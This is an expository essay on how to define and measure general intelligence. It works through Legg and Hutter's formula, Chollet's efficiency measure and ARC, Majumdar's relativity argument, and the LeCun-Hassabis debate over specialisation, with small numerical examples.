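*Functionalists* hold that mental states depend on what the parts of a system do, not on what they are made of. A functionalist could deny that feeling requires vulnerability and say that feeling depends on how a system evaluates its situation and uses that evaluation to direct its attention and actions. Another could agree that vulnerability matters but treat it as one more function. Engineers might then build a program whose memory decays whenever $h$ strays too far from its set point, and which has to keep repairing itself. Heylighen leaves open the possibility that non-biological systems could have experiences. He claims only that we are not yet ready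 to build a self-maintaining system as complex and sensitive as an organism.

A thermostat keeps a room near a set point, and a candle flame goes out without fuel, but hardly anyone thinks that either feels. So neither regulation nor vulnerability can be enough for feeling on its own, and combining them in a small program may not be enough either.

Measuring optimisation power can't settle the dispute either. Suppose a driver who dreads the dentist and a driverless car take the same route and arrive at the same minute. With the same preference ordering and baseline, they both score 20 bits. The score would be the same if the driver were calm or the car were terrified. Heylighen would have to look inside the car to find out whether it had a life that the journey could affect, and a functionalist would have to look there to find out how its parts evaluated the journey.

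## What "general" intelligence means if every learner is biased

An agent's optimisation power at one task, such as driving, doesn't show whether it can do another, such as cooking. "General" intelligence implies success at many tasks, so defining it requires choosing which tasks count and how much each one matters. It also requires deciding how to treat inductive bias, because a learner that does well on unfamiliar tasks owes part of its success to a bias that suits them. Some definitions count this success in full, and others discount it according to how much bias the learner started with.

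### Legg and Hutter's score

Legg and Hutter turned their definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula. The intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $E$ is the set of all computable environments, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the reward, from 0 to 1, that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates $\mu$. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. No computer can calculate the full score, but we can work out a small case by hand.

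Three games each have two buttons, one of which pays out on each turn. In the constant game, the left button always pays. In the alternating game, the left button pays first, then the right, and so on. In the coin game, a coin toss decides which button pays. Agent A presses the same button for as long as it pays and switches when it doesn't. Agent B alternates between the buttons, starting with left, whatever happens. A wins every turn of the constant game once it has found the left button. In the alternating game, it always presses the button that paid on the previous turn, so it never wins after the first turn.

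| Game | A's average reward | B's average reward | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Constant | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Alternating | 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/4 |

On machine 1, A scores 0.31 and B scores 0.25, but on machine 2, A scores 0.13 and B scores 0.34. Both agents behave the same way in each case, so their order depends only on the reference machine, the computer on which we measure program length. A scores higher only if the constant game's program is more than one bit shorter than the alternating game's. Leike and Hutter concluded in 2015 that the full score is just as subjective.

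B can't learn anything. It has a single built-in habit, and on machine 2 that habit is enough to beat an agent that responds to experience. Legg and Hutter's score therefore has no penalty for built-in bias, and an agent scores higher if its bias suits the environments with the most weight. AIXI gets the highest possible score because its prior uses the same weights. The score is a reasonable measure of what an agent can do, since a plumber born knowing about pipes would fix a leak as well as one who had trained for years. It is a less reasonable measure of how well the agent would cope with something its makers didn't foresee.

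### Counting what a system started with

Yudkowsky's definition, "efficient cross-domain optimization", doesn't list the domains or give them weights. To allow for built-in bias, we could divide optimisation power by the optimisation that had already gone into the system, as well as by the resources used, according to the summary in *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, had to search afresh in every game, but its programmers wrote it only once. *Measuring Optimization Power* points out that people are about as impressed by all its solutions together as they are by the writing of the program. But nobody knows how to calculate this earlier optimisation for a human brain, which has billions of years of natural selection behind it.

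Description length is easier to define. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce by the length of its complete description, including stored data. A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so it scores $\log_2 100 / 700$, or about 0.01. A table for numbers up to 100 scores about 0.0002, because its description has grown much faster than the logarithm of its number of outputs. A program for long multiplication stays the same length however large the numbers get, so its score rises without limit. Choi says the program "knows" multiplication and the tables only memorise it.

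This definition neatly separates generalising from memorising, but it doesn't measure breadth. The multiplication program's score goes to infinity even though the program can only multiply. Choi accepts that intelligence on this definition is always relative to a domain.

The AI researcher François Chollet counts both knowledge and practice against a system. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. If we leave out the weights he gives to different tasks and courses of training, the score for reaching a given level of skill at one task is

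$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}.$$

"Priors" here means everything relevant that the system knew beforehand, and all three quantities are fractions of the information in the solution. Suppose two learners take the same lessons in a new board game and reach the same level of skill. The difficulty is 0.4 and each learner gets 0.3 from the lessons, but one started with 0.5 of the solution and the other with 0.1. The first scores 0.4/(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.5, and the second scores 0.4/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1. By this measure, the chess knowledge people wrote into Stockfish lowers its score, as do the millions of practice games AlphaZero played.

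*On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024) shows that Chollet's formula for generalisation difficulty also depends on the choice of reference machine. The formula takes the length of the extra code needed to get from the best training-time solution to the full solution, and divides it by the length of the full solution. If these lengths are 1 bit and 100 bits, the difficulty is 0.01. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, the ratio becomes 1,000,001 to 1,000,100, or almost 1. A constant that hardly matters when lengths are added can therefore change their ratio enormously. Gurevich thinks Chollet's approach doesn't really depend on this mathematics, and one could also agree on a language with as little built-in information as possible.

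Chollet also designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which became the first version of ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only some of what psychologists call *core knowledge*, which people have at birth or acquire soon afterwards. Gurevich lists its main parts as objects, agents with goals, number and simple geometry.

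ARC therefore controls for bias by allowing only certain biases. A test-taker who knows about objects but has never read a book should be at no disadvantage, while one with no concept of an object would have to learn it from a handful of grids. The percentage of puzzles solved doesn't by itself measure efficiency. A system that has practised on a million similar puzzles might get the same mark as one that has never seen any, but Chollet's definition would rank the unpractised system much higher. Under that definition, it makes no difference whether we call a language model's pretraining prior knowledge or experience, because both count against the model.

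### No generality without a choice of tasks

All these definitions depend on a choice of tasks, and Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that any definition must. He treats artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a relation between an agent, a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. To qualify, the agent has to meet nine conditions, including transfer from old tasks to new ones and accurate confidence in its own success. The condition for breadth is that a task drawn at random from the distribution $\mu$ gives a performance $\Pi$ of at least $\theta$ with high probability:

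$$P_{\tau \sim \mu}\big(\Pi(\tau) \ge \theta\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

His theorem that generality is relative has a very short proof. Any agent that does well on one task and badly on another counts as general if all the probability is on the first task, but not if all of it is on the second. The same proof would show that nobody is good at sport in an absolute sense, since a tennis champion may be hopeless at rowing. That seems right, but people still say "good at sport" without much trouble because they have a rough idea of which sports count.

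Majumdar also argues that generality is fragile. Suppose an agent must succeed on at least 95% of tasks to count as general, and we move 6% of the probability to a task it always fails. It can then succeed on at most 94%, so it no longer qualifies. He describes such changes as "arbitrarily small", but his proof requires the change to be larger than the tolerated failure rate, here 5%. A tiny change can disqualify only an agent that barely qualifies, and one that succeeds on 98% of tasks will still qualify after any change that moves less than 3% of the probability.

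Majumdar also proves that when an agent must do well under every distribution of tasks, its lowest possible average score is its score on its worst task, because a distribution could contain only that task. An agent that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 on three tasks is guaranteed an average of only 0.1. He concludes that anyone who calls a system general must specify a distribution or limit the choice to a structured set of distributions.

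### Whether one broad distribution is enough

Many people who believe in general intelligence would accept that limit. *What are the no free lunch theorems*, a forum explainer, argues that AGI only has to perform well in our universe, which is highly structured. On this view, "general" means good at nearly all the problems that arise in our world, and a learner with a single broad bias might achieve that.

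We could take "the problems our world produces" to mean problems with short descriptions, as Goldblum and colleagues' results on compressible data suggest. But some of these are too hard for any practical learner. A good cipher produces its output from a short program and a short key, yet the output looks random without the key. Solomonoff induction would eventually predict it, but only because it has unlimited computing time.

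Human intelligence doesn't seem to cover all the easier compressible problems either. For example, we could scramble an ARC-style puzzle on a grid of 100 squares, numbered from 0 to 99, by moving the contents of square $n$ to square $37n$, wrapping around to 0 after 99. Doing this to every grid in the puzzle loses no information and lengthens the description by about a line of code. A learner biased only towards short programs would find the new puzzle slightly harder. Most people would presumably find it almost impossible, because scattering neighbouring squares leaves no shapes to see.

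Human biases fit a narrower set of problems, those of a physical world with lasting objects in three dimensions. This set is still broad enough to include most of what anyone wants a machine to do, but it doesn't determine how much each problem should count. If we weighted problems by how often they arise in the universe, the motion of hot gas in stars would count for far more than conversation or cooking. People give weight to conversation because they care about it. The reply to Majumdar therefore gives "general" a sensible meaning, but one that depends on human interests as well as physics.

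### LeCun and Hassabis

This question became a public argument in December 2025, when LeCun said on The Information Bottleneck podcast (*EP20*, 2025) that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He thinks people only seem general to themselves, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. His example was chess, which humans play badly compared with computers because they have too little memory to search the tree of possible moves.

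Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted the point behind the no free lunch theorems, that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he argued that a general system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and AI foundation models are approximately such systems. He also found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

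LeCun and his co-authors answered two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They deny confusing the two ideas and say that humans have neither kind of intelligence. Even if brains are roughly equivalent to universal computers, they have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny part of the space of possible problems. In their view, we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots.

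They are right that universality in Turing's sense proves little. Choi observes that a universal computer without a program has no intelligence. Success with "enough data" can also prove little, since a learner that merely memorises will master any finite function once it has seen every case. The important question is how much a learner can do with the data it can actually get. Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is better evidence because it concerns what people have done with ordinary lives and memories, on problems that played no part in their evolution.

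The chess example gives LeCun's side little support. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that computers easily play better. This shows that people are far from the best possible chess players, but a general system can still be mediocre. Showing that humans are narrow requires problems that other systems can learn and people can't, such as the scrambled grids.

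Part of the argument is about whether "general" can have a limited sense. It does in "general practitioner", a title nobody considers a contradiction even though these doctors don't treat every disease. Goldfeder and colleagues, however, call it a contradiction for Chollet to describe human intelligence as "general" in a limited sense. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, recalls the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's advice to judge such definitions by whether they are satisfactory and useful, not by whether they are true. Zoologists, for example, stopped counting whales as fish because the narrower concept was more useful to them. By this test, "general" is worth keeping if it marks a difference that matters, such as the obvious one between a person who can learn both shogi and Go and a network that can play only shogi.

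### Specialists and generalists

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for what they call *superhuman adaptable intelligence*. Such a system could learn to outdo people at anything people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but they reject his use of humans as the benchmark. They don't specify which tasks are useful, so their definition also needs someone to supply a distribution over tasks.

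One argument for specialisation is that resources are finite, so a system that spreads them over infinitely many tasks can give almost nothing to each. But this assumes that learning one task doesn't help with the others. Suppose a system splits 100 hours of training equally among ten tasks, and an hour on any task counts as some fraction of an hour on each of the rest. Each task then gets 10 hours of direct training plus that fraction of the other 90.

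| Training | No transfer: own task | No transfer: other tasks | Transfer of 0.8: own task | Transfer of 0.8: other tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Specialist, 100 hours on one task | 100 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Generalist, 10 hours on each | 10 | 10 | 82 | 82 |

The specialist wins at its own task in both cases, by a factor of ten without transfer but only by about a fifth with it. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that transfer can also be negative, when tasks compete for the same parts of a network. How much a generalist loses therefore depends on the tasks, and no theorem can settle it in advance. *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant*, a forum post, adds that one could combine all the specialists into a single larger system with a larger budget. In the example, a generalist with 1,000 hours would at least match the 100-hour specialist on every task.

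Goldfeder and colleagues would reply that such a system is a team of specialists. They regard models that route different queries to different parts of the network as evidence for their view. They also distinguish specialisation from built-in knowledge, which lets them accept Sutton's bitter lesson. Engineers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts protein folding, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. AlphaZero, which uses a separate network for each game, fits this description well.

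### What each side expects on unfamiliar tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues predict that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry won't match the best specialist at either, unless it divides internally into specialists. They expect systems with a *world model* to learn fastest. Such a model predicts the consequences of actions in a compact form instead of predicting every pixel or word. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, LeCun has also said that real intelligence appears when one solves new problems without prior training, and that current language models aren't intelligent. He should therefore expect them to do much worse as problems become less like their training text.

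Hassabis's position implies that a general architecture will learn an unfamiliar task if it gets enough time, memory and data, not that any existing model can do so. In January 2026 he called the systems of the time "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026).

Success on familiar kinds of task can't decide between them. Majumdar bounds how misleading practice results can be. If an agent trains on $n$ tasks and absorbs $I$ nats of information about them (a nat is about 1.44 bits), its average score in practice should differ from its average on fresh tasks by at most $\sqrt{2I/n}$. With 4,000 tasks and 20 nats, the difference is at most 0.1. A smaller $I$ makes practice results a better guide, which is the opposite of Majumdar's inference that an agent that absorbs very little can't give reliable evidence of broad transfer. The bound holds only if the fresh tasks come from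 the same distribution as the practice ones, so it doesn't apply to unfamiliar kinds of task.

Both predictions are also easy to defend against contrary results. If a system fails, a supporter of Hassabis can say that it needed more time, and if it succeeds, a supporter of LeCun can say that the task must have resembled something in its training. To prevent this, researchers would have to fix the budget and the measure of unfamiliarity before the test. They could, for example, count the worked examples a system needs to solve ordinary grid puzzles, then count again with the squares scrambled by a simple rule it has never met. If the number rose only from three to five, the system would have a very broad bias. If it rose from three to 3,000, the system would be relying on which squares are next to each other, as people probably do. People are the usual standard of generality, and testing them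 in the same way would show how general that standard is.
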